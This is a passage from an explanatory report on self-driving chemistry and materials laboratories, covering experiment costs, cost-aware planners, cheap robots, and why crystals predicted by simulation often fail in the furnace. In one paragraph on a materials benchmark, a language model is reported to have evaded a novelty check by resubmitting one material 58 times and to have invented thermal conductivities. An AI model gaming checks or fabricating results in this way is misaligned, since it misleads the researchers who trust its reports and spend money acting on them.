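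The detector limits how little material an experiment can use. Óptima's NMR instrument combined 32 scans for each result. Halving the amount of product in the detector would halve the signal, so the instrument would need four times as many scans to get an equally clear result. At some point the extra measuring time costs more than the reagents saved by using less material.

Dispensing also limits how small a sample can be. An error of one microlitre is 0.5% of a 200-microlitre dose but 5% of a 20-microlitre dose. If a robot can't reliably dispense less than 20 microlitres, it can't make a small sample with only a trace of one ingredient unless someone dilutes that ingredient first.

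The result also has to hold at a larger scale. Pilon and colleagues repeated their best conditions with more material. They report yields at both scales for four reactions.

| Reaction | Increase in scale | Yield in the robot | Yield after scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a trifluoromethyl group | About 15 times | 71% | 70% |
| Adding an ethyl group to a pyridine | 40 times | 58% | 42% |
| Replacing hydrogen with deuterium | 8 times | 70% ± 10% | 52% |
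| Joining two molecules into a ring with light | 34 times | Over 99% | 80% |

Only the first yield stayed nearly the same at the larger scale. The others fell by 16 to about 20 percentage points, although Pilon and colleagues describe the transfer as reliable. Purification loses some product, so the larger scale may not have caused the whole drop. Selectivity changed less. The pyridine reaction, for example, gave 94% of the wanted product relative to the unwanted one at both scales.

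Small-scale results can still guide a planner if yields fall after scale-up, as long as the best conditions stay the best. Scaling up only those conditions does not test whether they do. Even the larger reactions were run at about a millimole or less. A production reactor is much wider than a laboratory tube, so heat escapes more slowly and light reaches less of the liquid, which may change the best conditions.

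### Cheaper routes to the same molecule

A laboratory can also save money by making the same molecule in fewer steps. For example, if each step has a yield of 80%, a five-step route turns 33% of the starting material into product, while a three-step route turns 51%. The shorter route therefore needs about two molecules of starting material for each molecule of product, instead of three. It also saves time: each joining reaction in Seifrid and colleagues' laboratory takes 16 hours, so removing two would cut the latency by 32 hours.

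RouteScore quantifies the cost of a synthesis route that combines manual and automated steps. Seifrid and colleagues present it as a way for software to design materials that are cheaper to make but keep their important properties. Including both kinds of step matters because the cheapest route may differ between a chemist and a robot. Weighing powders and separating liquids are easy for people but difficult for most robots, so a longer route that avoids these steps may cost less in an automated laboratory.

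A route score is only as accurate as the yields and prices used to calculate it, and nobody knows a new molecule's yields in advance. A search that strongly favours cheap routes may also miss an expensive molecule that performs much better, even though chemists can sometimes find a cheaper route once they know a molecule is worth making.

### Planners that take cost into account

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation treats all experiments as equally expensive, so its first batch may require five new ligands even when the laboratory could learn almost as much from the one it already has.

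Schoepfer and colleagues developed cost-informed Bayesian optimisation, or CIBO, to avoid this. CIBO subtracts a cost from the expected improvement of each experiment:

adjusted score = expected improvement − S × price.

The price is zero if the laboratory already owns the ingredient or is buying it for another experiment in the same batch. The factor S puts money and improvement on the same scale:

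S = λ × largest expected improvement / average price.

The user sets λ. At zero, cost does not affect the planner's choices, and larger values make the planner less likely to buy. The main tests used λ = 1.

Suppose the average ligand costs $100 and the largest expected improvement is 5 percentage points, so S is 0.05 (illustrative figures). The expected improvement is 2 points for an experiment with a ligand the laboratory already owns and 5 points for one with a new ligand. If the new ligand costs $40, its adjusted score is 3 and the planner selects it. If it costs $80, its score is 1 and the planner selects the owned ligand. As results come in, the expected improvement from the owned ligand may fall, and the new one may then be worth buying.

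Schoepfer and colleagues tested CIBO by replaying published experiments in batches of five, averaging over 100 runs. The first dataset contains 1,728 results for a direct arylation, the type of reaction in the earlier contest between chemists and an optimiser. CIBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation both started with the results for one cheap, poor ligand. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation passed 99% yield after 25 more experiments, at a ligand cost of $1,592. CIBO needed 40 experiments, but the ligands cost only $1,156.

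That is a saving of 27%. Schoepfer and colleagues report 38% because they divide the difference by the smaller amount. After 100 experiments, ordinary optimisation had used all 12 ligands, at a cost of $2,082, while CIBO had used 10, at a cost of $1,221, a saving of 41%.

The comparison counts only the price of the ligands, and CIBO ran 15 more experiments to save $436. If each experiment costs more than $29 in labour, solvents and other items, CIBO is the more expensive choice. It also needed eight rounds instead of five, which would add three days if the laboratory ran one round a day.

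The second dataset has 363 results for reactions that attach palladium-activated rings to four different nitrogen compounds. Schoepfer and colleagues treated each compound as a separate problem and measured the cost of reaching a 70% yield. CIBO reduced this cost by 93%, 68% and 54% for three of the compounds. It saved nothing on the fourth because it reached the target only after every ingredient had been bought.

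These savings are high partly because ordinary optimisation required all the available ingredients almost at once. A chemist would probably not have bought them all, so the savings over normal practice are likely to be smaller. The tests also assume that a bottle never runs out, which is reasonable for a campaign that uses milligrams but not grams.

**Dividing by cost.** An older and simpler rule divides each experiment's expected improvement by its cost, and the planner runs the experiment with the highest ratio. This works badly when the best conditions are expensive. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Perrone and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with ordinary expected improvement on 20 problems in tuning machine-learning programs, with computing time as the cost. Dividing by cost did worse on nine of them. In one case, the best settings were among the slowest to test, and the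 planner spent its time on many quick but worse settings.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the influence of cost as the campaign proceeds. The planner maximises

expected improvement / cost^α,

where α is the share of the budget still unspent after the starting set. It falls from one to zero during the campaign. Suppose one experiment has an expected improvement of 6 and costs €60, and another has an expected improvement of 1 and costs €5 (illustrative figures). At the start, the scores are 0.10 and 0.20, so the planner chooses the cheap experiment. Halfway through the budget, they are 0.77 and 0.45, and it chooses the expensive one.

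The planner also starts with many cheap experiments instead of a few at average cost. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, 15 cheap points cost the same as a grid of four and cover the space much better. Together, the two changes saved about 40% of the computing time on average compared with the next best method, and the starting set contributed more of the gain. The risk in chemistry is that if all the cheap experiments use the same poor ligand, they may reveal little about other ligands.

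**Cost as the goal.** These planners all try to make the campaign cheaper, but a campaign can also look for a cheaper product. In a campaign that Möller and colleagues cite, Smith and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory for six rounds of experiments aimed at lowering the reagent cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the machinery of cells but no living cells. Savings on the product matter more when a laboratory or factory will make it many times, so such a campaign can be worthwhile even if its experiments are expensive.

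### Low-cost laboratories

The other way to lower the average cost is to buy cheaper equipment. Pilon and colleagues put the price of high-end systems with robot arms, liquid handlers and pumps at more than $100,000, not counting analytical instruments. Their first robot, RoboChem, cost about $50,000 without its NMR instrument, which was the most expensive part.

The University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex democratisation of the autonomous synthesis robot* (2026) gives an estimated price of $5,000 for the new version. Its builders use 3D-printed parts, cheap Arduino controllers and pumps that they assemble themselves. At that price, the robot collects samples in vials for a person to take to a shared instrument, so it does not run a closed loop. With an NMR instrument attached, as in Óptima's campaign, it can run without that person but costs much more.

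The instrument saves money only if the laboratory measures enough samples. Suppose it costs €50,000, and a technician whose time costs €40 an hour takes 15 minutes to carry and measure a batch of four samples by hand (illustrative figures). The manual work then costs €2.50 a sample, so the instrument pays for itself after 20,000 samples. A laboratory that needs results quickly may still want to buy it sooner, because the robot would no longer have to wait for the technician every night.

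Pilon and colleagues also built a cheap Raman spectrometer, which identifies molecules by how they scatter laser light. It has lower resolution and more noise than a commercial one. The team measured the size of its errors and gave the planner this information, so that it would not treat a reading that was high by chance as a good result. The planner still found useful conditions for the deuterium reaction, but the yield was uncertain by 10 percentage points.

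Cheap instruments are best suited to experiments with cheap samples, because they may be noisier and need more measurements. An instrument with twice the noise of another needs four measurements to match the precision of one. If each measurement needs a fresh sample, 500 results require 1,500 extra samples. These would cost €6,000 at €4 each but €150,000 at €100 each (illustrative figures), and the larger sum is far more than the price of a better instrument.

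Low-cost robots also handle a narrower range of chemistry. Lab Manager's *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* lists solids, air-sensitive chemistry and extremely harsh conditions as current problems for the RoboChem-Flex approach. In one of Pilon and colleagues' own campaigns, protein came out of solution and partly blocked the tubing.

BRINE, a laboratory at the University of Arizona, is simple but precise. In *BRINE*, Ramezani, Nandi and colleagues (2025) combined a commercial pipetting robot with a 3D-printed electrode holder and an instrument that measures how well a salt solution conducts electricity. The robot mixes a solution, dips the electrodes into it, then washes and dries them. It tested 114 mixtures in about 10 hours and another 120 in about 12 hours, or one every five to six minutes. Fifteen measurements of one mixture varied by 0.6% and agreed closely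 with a measurement of a sample prepared by hand.

BRINE gives up versatility instead. It can make only one kind of measurement so far, and it holds a limited number of samples. In campaigns longer than two days, water evaporates from the stock solutions and changes their concentrations. Ramezani and colleagues call BRINE cost-effective, but their main article gives no total price to compare with other systems.

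Some systems cost even less. *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers* (Xu, Zhang and Luo, 2025) describes Archerfish, a consumer 3D printer converted for about $500 to deposit up to 250 material compositions a minute. Comparable commercial printing systems often cost more than $100,000. *Low-cost, open-source robotic system* (Irving, 2025) reports on a robot that undergraduates at the University of Toronto built for less than $500.

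| System | Reported price | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Archerfish | About $500 | Converted 3D printer |
| Toronto student robot | Less than $500 | Built by undergraduates |
| RoboChem-Flex | About $5,000 | A person takes samples to a shared instrument |
| First RoboChem | About $50,000 | NMR instrument not included |
| High-end systems | Over $100,000 | Analytical instruments not included |

Labour can make a system expensive even when its purchase price is low. Seifrid and colleagues note that ready-made systems are often much more expensive but easier to set up, while home-built ones take much more time at the start. As an illustration, if a researcher who costs €5,000 a month spends six months building and testing a robot, that adds €30,000 to the price of the parts.

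### Large shared facilities

An expensive laboratory can have a low average cost per experiment if it runs enough of them. For illustration, equipment costs €10 per experiment at a €1 million facility that runs 100,000 experiments, the same as for a €5,000 robot that runs 500. If the facility ran only 10,000 experiments, its equipment would cost €100 per experiment.

Sharing a facility between many research groups is one way to keep it busy. Canty and colleagues compare large central facilities with networks of small laboratories. A central facility can afford better equipment, maintain common standards and employ specialist staff. But a specialised instrument that only a few users need may be hard to justify, and groups have to compete for time. A small laboratory can adapt its equipment quickly, but it has to maintain that equipment itself and prove that its data are reliable.

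Canty and colleagues also suggest combining the two. A group could develop and debug its procedure on a cheap robot, then send it to a central facility. Mistakes would use up inexpensive samples on a machine nobody else is waiting for. The group would still have to check that the procedure works on the facility's equipment, and the wait for a place in the schedule could be longer than the campaign.

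## Why materials that look stable in simulation fail in the laboratory

Researchers can run fewer experiments by testing candidates on a computer first and making only the promising ones. The largest screens cover millions of crystals. But many crystals that look stable in a calculation do not form in a furnace, or form without the predicted property. This mismatch between prediction and experiment is called the sim-to-real gap.

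### How computers screen crystals

A screen starts by generating candidate structures. The simplest method swaps elements in a known crystal for similar ones, such as strontium for barium. Random structure search scatters atoms in a small box and lets them settle into a low-energy arrangement. Generative models learn from known crystals and produce new ones directly. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) found that swapping elements was still better at producing new stable materials, though many closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

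The software then calculates each candidate's energy, usually with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for molecules and crystals. DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which is much simpler than tracking how every electron moves relative to all the others. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so physicists use approximations called functionals. The software moves the atoms towards lower energy and recalculates until the energy stops falling.

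Early DFT calculations took hours per structure on a supercomputer, while machine-learning models trained on large databases can predict properties in seconds (Lookman, Liu and Gao, *Materials Informatics*, 2026). Many screens therefore use a machine-learning model first and run DFT only on the best candidates. The software then ranks the candidates by energy above hull, which is how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable mixture of competing phases.

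### A hull for two elements

Suppose two elements, A and B, form three compounds. A compound's formation energy is its energy minus the energy of the same atoms in the pure elements, so pure A and pure B have formation energies of zero. The energies below are illustrative and in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

| Compound | Share of B | Formation energy | Best competing mixture | Energy above hull |
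|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | 25% | −0.25 | A and AB, at −0.20 | 0 |
| AB | 50% | −0.40 | A₃B and AB₃, at −0.20 | 0 |
| AB₃ | 75% | −0.15 | AB and B, at −0.20 | 0.05 |

AB₃ has a negative formation energy, so it is more stable than a mixture of the pure elements. But its four atoms could rearrange into one unit of AB and two atoms of B. The average energy would be (2 × −0.40 + 2 × 0)/4 = −0.20 eV per atom, which is 0.05 eV per atom lower than that of AB₃. On a graph of energy against composition, straight lines joining A, A₃B, AB and B form the hull, and AB₃ lies 0.05 eV per atom above it.

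A compound's energy above hull depends on which competing compounds researchers know about. If someone discovers a compound AB₂ at −0.36 eV, the energy above hull of AB₃ rises from 0.05 to 0.12 eV, because a mixture of AB₂ and B with the same overall composition as AB₃ has an energy of −0.27 eV. The review *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) describes hull energies as often incomplete for this reason.

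Most screens accept crystals with energies slightly above the convex hull, because the calculations contain errors and some unstable crystals last indefinitely. Common cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.1 eV per atom.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

The best-known screen is GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. The Google team trained a neural network on about 69,000 materials, used it to filter more than a billion candidates, and ran DFT on the most promising. It added the DFT results to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds. The share of selected structures that were stable in DFT rose from less than 6% in the first round to more than 80% by the end.

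GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable against the phases known at the time. Many of them competed with each other, as AB₂ and AB₃ do in the example, and 381,000 remained on the final hull.

The 80% measures how well the network predicted DFT results, not how often a laboratory could make the crystals. Merchant and colleagues found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures, so some predictions were right. The success rate is unknown because nobody counted the failed attempts.

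In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (April 2024), the experimental materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri searched the database for compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. About 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,500 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these radioactive elements appeared in about 11% of the database. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so most laboratories could never make the actinium compounds.

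Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known type of structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a counterpart, all ten would match less than 5% of the time. A new composition in a known structure can still be valuable, and they called one such prediction impressive. Their more serious objection was that many entries differed from known crystals only because the calculation placed similar atoms in an orderly pattern that real crystals would not have.

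Both papers are now history, but later screens have run into the same problems because they use the same kind of calculation.

### What the calculation leaves out

A standard DFT energy describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, the most stable phase is the one with the lowest free energy,

G = H − TS,

where H is the enthalpy, which for a solid is close to the calculated energy, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy. Heat therefore favours structures with high entropy, even if their energy is higher. Cristobalite, a high-temperature form of silica, is an example. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, found 21 silica structures within 0.01 eV of the hull in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Cristobalite was not among them, although they describe it as the second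 most common form. A screen with that cutoff would have rejected a well-known mineral.

Entropy also favors random mixing of atoms. In many real crystals, two elements share one kind of site at random, but a DFT calculation needs a specific element at each site, so it usually models an ordered version. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the two to mix, which would give the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. Random mixing in equal amounts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per mixing ion, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 eV per mixing ion, or 0.03 eV per atom of the whole compound. The ordered version would need a larger energy advantage than that to be stable at that temperature, which is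 unlikely for such similar ions.

Ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the effect is visible in GNoME's database. Its four most common symmetry types, which account for about 34% of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the main database of experimental crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of entries. *Dis-GEN* (2025) describes a generative model designed for disordered crystals. It can propose them directly by assigning fractions of two elements to the same site.

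Energy differences also do not show how fast a reaction will go. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite at normal pressure but does not turn into it, because the atoms would first have to break strong bonds. Slow reactions can also make a stable material hard to produce. Dolomite, a carbonate of calcium and magnesium, is stable at room temperature and common in old rocks, but chemists have long struggled to grow it at that temperature because its atoms order so slowly. Machine-learned substitutes for energy calculations can be especially poor at predicting reaction rates. Huerta and colleagues warn that standard models, trained on molecules near their resting shapes, fail badly when bonds break and form.

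Competing phases can take up most of the ingredients even when the target forms. Prein and colleagues tried to make one crystal form of Y₂MnFeO₆, an oxide of yttrium, manganese and iron, but it made up only 3.3% of their sample. Most of the sample consisted of two other known forms with the same formula.

Some ingredients evaporate before they can react. Prein and colleagues give the example of Cu₆Te₂Mo₂H₂Cl₄O₁₅, a proposed crystal with a plausible formula but volatile components that would be hard to keep in a single solid at furnace temperatures. Ingredients can also become trapped in an unreactive solid. When researchers at Microsoft heated chromium metal with tantalum oxide to make TaCr₂O₆, some of the chromium ended up as Cr₂O₃, a very stable oxide. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, estimates that the oxide made up 10% of the sample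 by weight.

Finally, the calculated energies can be wrong. GNoME lists TbSmF₃₀, which has far more fluorine than its two metal atoms could normally bind, and some of it is present as F₂ molecules inside the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries arise because DFT is poor at comparing the energy of a solid with that of a gas. When Merchant and colleagues rechecked GNoME's two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate functional, 84% remained stable, so the choice of functional changed the prediction for the other 16%. This check compared one approximation with another and would not reveal any errors the two share.

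### What counts as a failure

Some candidates never form, and the furnace produces other compounds instead. When a material is described as impossible to make, it usually means that nobody has found a way yet. One failed attempt does not prove that it cannot be made, because another temperature or set of ingredients might work.

Other candidates form, but with a different crystal structure from the one predicted. Prein and colleagues aimed for one crystal form of Eu₂WO₆, an oxide of europium and tungsten, and got another at about 88% purity. Such a product may still be useful, but the simulation calculated properties for a different structure.

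A candidate can also form as predicted but lack the desired property. This failure usually takes the most work to discover, because the laboratory must first make the sample, confirm its structure and test it. If 40% of the candidates form correctly and a quarter of those have the property (illustrative figures), only 10% of the attempts succeed, so judging a stability screen by how many candidates form would overstate its success rate fourfold.

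### The precision of a screen

The precision of a screen is the share of the candidates it passes that prove good in the laboratory. Suppose a share b of all candidates is good, and the screen passes a share s of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones. Then

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates, or 0.1%, are good. A screen that passes 80% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones would pass 80 good candidates and 999 bad ones. Its precision would be 80/1,079, or about 7%. The laboratory would need about 14 syntheses per success instead of 1,000, but 13 of the 14 would still fail. A full load of the 16-sample oven described earlier would have a 71% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 1.6% without the screen.

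Rejecting more of the bad candidates helps more than recovering the good ones the screen misses. The laboratory would need about 7 syntheses per success if the screen passed only 0.5% of the bad candidates, compared with 11 if it passed every good candidate but still 1% of the bad ones.

Precision also depends on the share of good materials among the candidates. If 10% of the candidates were good, the same screen would have a precision of 90%. A screen that is precise on a test set with many good materials may therefore be less precise on unexplored crystals, where good ones are probably much rarer.

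### MatterGen's test case

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, gave researchers a chance to test predictions in a furnace. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained to reverse a process that gradually scrambles the elements, positions and cell shapes of known crystals until they are random. It can therefore turn a random arrangement into a plausible crystal, and it can also aim for a chosen property. The team calculated the energies of 1,024 of its crystals, and 75% lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

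For the laboratory test, the team chose the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. MatterGen generated 32,768 candidates, 8,192 for each of four target values. The team removed duplicates, known materials, unstable structures and everything without oxygen, which left 75. After experts inspected these, the team tried to make four and succeeded with one. One success in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%, so the test is weak evidence of how precise the screen is.

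The successful sample was TaCr₂O₆, but its tantalum and chromium were mixed at random instead of in the predicted order. The target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and density functional theory (DFT) predicted 222. Zeni and colleagues pressed a small tip into the sample at four places and estimated the bulk modulus from the sample's stiffness. The average was 158 GPa and the highest value was 169. They use the highest value, which is within 20% of the target, because the powder sample probably contained gaps that would lower the measured stiffness. The average is 21% below the target and 29% below the DFT prediction.

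Juelsholt later showed that the material was not new. Chemists had reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure in 1971. That compound was in the data that MatterGen's developers used to check novelty, but the check missed the match. The known compound contains equal amounts of the two metals and has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than any of the new measurements.

The two sides also disagree about what the sample contained. Zeni and colleagues report two chromium atoms per tantalum atom and 2% Cr₂O₃ by weight. Juelsholt reanalysed their X-ray data and found about 1.3 chromium atoms per tantalum atom and 10% Cr₂O₃. His analysis is more credible, because the original one assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. He acknowledges that his figure could be inaccurate because the original paper does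 not describe the instrument.

MatterGen also produced more than 2,000 experimentally known crystals that were not in its training data, which is good evidence that it can generate structures that exist. The laboratory test is much weaker evidence that it can find new materials.

### Computed energies and measured catalysts

A stable catalyst also has to speed up the intended reaction. In *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)*, Abed, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether calculations can predict how well a catalyst does this. They made 572 samples from 13 elements and measured how well many of them produced hydrogen or converted carbon dioxide into other chemicals.

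The team calculated adsorption energies for 19,406 materials. Adsorption energy measures how strongly a molecule or atom sticks to a surface. A good catalyst holds the reacting molecules firmly enough for them to react but loosely enough to release the product. The calculations required 685 million structural relaxations, most of them done with a machine-learned substitute for DFT.

The team had difficulty even making the intended materials. After combining similar samples, the team had 179 compositions to compare with the calculations, and only 43 matched a computed crystal structure. Some of the others may have had the right structure but been too poorly crystallised for X-rays to identify it.

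The team then trained models on some compositions and tested them on others. The table shows R², the share of variation in the measurements that each model explained.

| Information given to the model | Hydrogen production | Carbon dioxide conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Adsorption energies | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Properties of the elements, such as atomic radius | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.21 |

An R² of 0.59 means the typical prediction error is about 36% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average. With an R² of 0.05, the error is less than 3% smaller, which is almost useless for choosing experiments. The figures for carbon dioxide refer to the hydrogen that forms as a by-product. For carbon monoxide, one of the main products, even the team's best model had no predictive power for new compositions.

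For hydrogen production, a model based on simple properties of the elements did almost as well as one that used calculated adsorption energies, which take a lot of computing time. But when the team applied both models to all 19,406 materials, the model with adsorption energies placed platinum, one of the best catalysts known, near the top, although no training sample contained it. The other model ranked about half of the materials above platinum. The calculations were therefore more useful for materials unlike the training samples.

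Carbon dioxide conversion can yield many products, and the outcome depends on the liquid, the acidity and the reactor, all of which the calculations left out. Computed energies can still help as one input among several. In the later search for a propylene catalyst, Kim and colleagues used a model that combined adsorption energies with composition. The search succeeded, but they did not measure how much the computed energies contributed.

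### Language models that design materials

Language models can now run a computational screen by themselves. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* (2026), seven models searched for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, which chipmakers need to cool stacked chips. Candidates had to meet limits on thermal conductivity, electrical behaviour and stiffness. They also had to be dynamically stable, meaning that their atoms return to their places after a small push. This requirement is weaker than lying near the hull, because a dynamically stable crystal can still be much less stable than a competing phase.

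All seven models found candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.0 per run, Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.4, and the lowest average was 1.3. Together they produced more than 500 previously unknown materials.

The models also had to give a recipe for making each material as a thin film. Another language model graded these recipes using criteria written by experts, who also checked its grading. Only one recipe was plausible enough for a reviewer to attempt. Discovered Materials gives a breakdown for four models, and the share of their recipes with critical flaws ranged from 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Kimi K3. The most common flaw was the lack of a reasonable way to form the intended phase.

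More than one of the 500 materials might exist, since a chemist could find a better route to some of the others. But according to Discovered Materials, an experiment often costs hundreds of dollars. If each experiment cost $300, trying every candidate once would cost about $150,000, with little reason to expect many successes.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, getting past the novelty check by describing it with larger and larger repeating units. In another, it gave made-up thermal conductivities in 15 submissions in a row. A laboratory that uses such a model needs to recalculate the properties and remove duplicates before starting synthesis.

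### Predicting what can be made

Synthesisability models are designed to predict directly whether a laboratory can make a material. Most are trained on databases of crystals that chemists have made, with calculated crystals that nobody has made as negative examples. Nobody has tried to make some of those calculated crystals, so they may be wrongly labelled as negatives. Self-driving laboratories could supply records of failed attempts, which the databases rarely include.

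Such models are needed because a hull cutoff rejects many real materials. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a cutoff of 0.1 eV per atom rejects 7,132 of 44,541 materials that chemists have already made. The paper's model, SyntheFormer, recovered 95% of the rejected materials. This recovery rate is useful only if the model also rejects most materials that cannot be made, since a model that accepted everything would recover 100%.

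Many models that predict whether a material can be synthesized classify too many materials as makeable. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) tested four of them. SynCoTrain's scores stayed roughly the same however far a material lay above the hull, and only SynthNN gave scores near zero to the most unstable materials. Even among materials near the hull, the other three models classified 58% to 89% as makeable, compared with 23% for SynthNN, and a second thermodynamic measure suggested that those three overestimated how many could be made.

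SynthNN did less well when Prein and colleagues tested models against records of what chemists have made. Its precision was 43%, compared with 53% for a simple cutoff of 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and 76% for Prein and colleagues' own model. Their model combines a score for the chemical formula with one for the crystal structure. All three methods found about 80% of the known materials.

Chemists had already made about 28% of the compositions in that dataset. The reported figures imply that Prein and colleagues' model passed about 10% of the unmade compositions, while the hull cutoff passed about 27%. At the same rates, in a pool where only 1% of the candidates can be made, about 8% of the candidates passed by the model would be ones that can be made, compared with about 3% for the hull cutoff. The true percentages may be higher, because some of the unmade compositions can probably be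 made.

Prein and colleagues also tested their model in the laboratory. They scored 4.4 million calculated structures and kept only those with very high scores. They then removed non-oxides, toxic compounds and compounds containing platinum-group metals, which left about 500. A language model and human experts cut the list to 80. The team chose 24 of these with similar recipes, so that each batch of 12 could share a furnace. Other models, trained on published recipes, chose the ingredients and temperatures. The experiments took three days.

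Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles so firmly that the team could not analyse them. Of the other 16, seven contained the target, two had formed a crystal structure that was different or could not be identified with certainty, and seven had failed. Prein and colleagues report a success rate of 44%, but counting the stuck samples as failures lowers it to 29%, or about three and a half attempts per success. The seven successes also appear to include the Y₂MnFeO₆ sample, which contained only 3.3% of the target material. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* gives the A-Lab's reported result as 41 of 58 targets, a higher rate, but that figure depends on how the A-Lab team identified the products.

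Most of Prein and colleagues' successful products resembled known compounds. Three were nearly identical to materials in the training data. Others were missing from that data because of database errors, so they are a fair test of whether the model can identify crystals that can be made. One GNoME prediction, Nd₃BTeO₉, formed at more than 95% purity, though another group had already reported making it. These scores can therefore identify crystals that can be made in a furnace, but success with really new chemistry is likely to be less common.

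### Using simulation as prior knowledge

A simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed even when its predictions are wrong. A planner can treat the predictions as a first guess and correct them with measurements, instead of using them to accept or reject candidates.

Gongora, Snapp and colleagues (2021), in *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation*, tested this with a robot that 3D-prints small plastic structures and crushes them. The first goal was high resilience, the energy a structure can absorb and still spring back. A standard engineering simulation predicted resilience well. The planner then modelled only the discrepancy,

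δ(x) = measured result − simulated result,

for each design x. Adding the predicted discrepancy to the simulation gave a corrected prediction, and Bayesian optimisation used this to choose the next design.

The team ran three physical campaigns with the simulation and three without it. After three experiments, the simulation-guided designs were 71% more resilient, but after 30 the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The simulation therefore reduced the number of experiments needed for a good design about tenfold but did not improve the final design. Tests on existing data suggested that errors of about 10% in the simulation would hardly matter. Larger errors slowed the search, especially when the simulation overestimated performance.

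The second goal was toughness, the total energy a structure absorbs as it is crushed. The simulated resilience explained only about 1% of the variation in measured toughness, and tests on existing data suggested that using it in the same way would not help. The team instead used the simulation to identify structures too strong to crush within the allowed force, which let the planner avoid about 9% of the possible designs. They also used the simulated forces to convert the measurements into a quantity easier to model. Together, these changes led to designs about 15% tougher than those from ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

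### Learning to correct a biased simulator

Multi-fidelity methods extend this idea to several sources of information that differ in cost and accuracy, such as a learned model, DFT and a laboratory test. A common version assumes that

laboratory result = ρ × simulated result + δ(x).

The factor ρ corrects the scale of the simulated values, and δ(x) is a correction that can differ between candidates. The planner estimates both from candidates it has simulated and tested in the laboratory, usually modeling δ(x) as a Gaussian process.

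Suppose a simulation overestimates a property by about 32 units for oxides and 5 for nitrides (illustrative figures, with ρ = 1). It predicts 120 for a new oxide and 100 for a new nitride, so a laboratory relying on these predictions would make the oxide first. Subtracting the overestimates gives 88 for the oxide and 95 for the nitride, which makes the nitride the better choice. If the simulation had been 32 units too high for both, its original ranking would have been correct. Errors that differ between types of material therefore matter most when choosing experiments.

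The planner can also choose whether to run a simulation or an experiment next by comparing how much useful information each gives for its cost. If a €1 simulation gives a tenth as much information as a €50 experiment (illustrative figures), the simulation gives five times as much information per euro. This comparison changes during the campaign, because more simulations cannot reveal how the simulator differs from the laboratory. A planner that relies on a badly biased simulator can spend its budget in the wrong region, and may do worse than one that ignores the simulator.

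Results from earlier campaigns can mislead a planner in the same way. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that old data may reflect different calibration, suppliers or equipment. It finds that no experiment has yet convincingly shown that pre-training a model on earlier campaigns improves a new materials search, and it recommends comparing any pre-trained model with one that has not been pre-trained. A laboratory can do this without extra experiments by fitting both models to its first results and checking which better predicts the next batch.

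## Why predicted molecules and reactions fail in the flask

Energy above hull is a poor predictor of whether a laboratory can make an organic molecule. Most organic molecules are less stable than some other arrangement of the same atoms, and they last because their bonds are slow to break. Making one requires finding a series of reactions that leads to it. Each reaction has to work before the next can start, and the laboratory still has to purify and measure the product.

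### From a designed molecule to a measured one

Jensen (2025), in *AI, Automation, and Robotics Transform Chemical Discovery and Development*, describes a self-driving laboratory at MIT that searches for new dyes. A generative model proposes groups to attach to a molecular core. Other models then predict the properties of each resulting molecule, such as the wavelength of light it absorbs.

A route planner called ASKCOS then works backwards from the proposed molecule. It looks for a bond that a known type of reaction could form and splits the molecule there into simpler ones. If suppliers sell all of these, the route is complete. Otherwise, ASKCOS splits them again. Only about 10% to 20% of the proposed dyes had a route that ended in purchasable materials, even though the team had chosen a generative method that reduces the risk of proposing molecules that can't be made.

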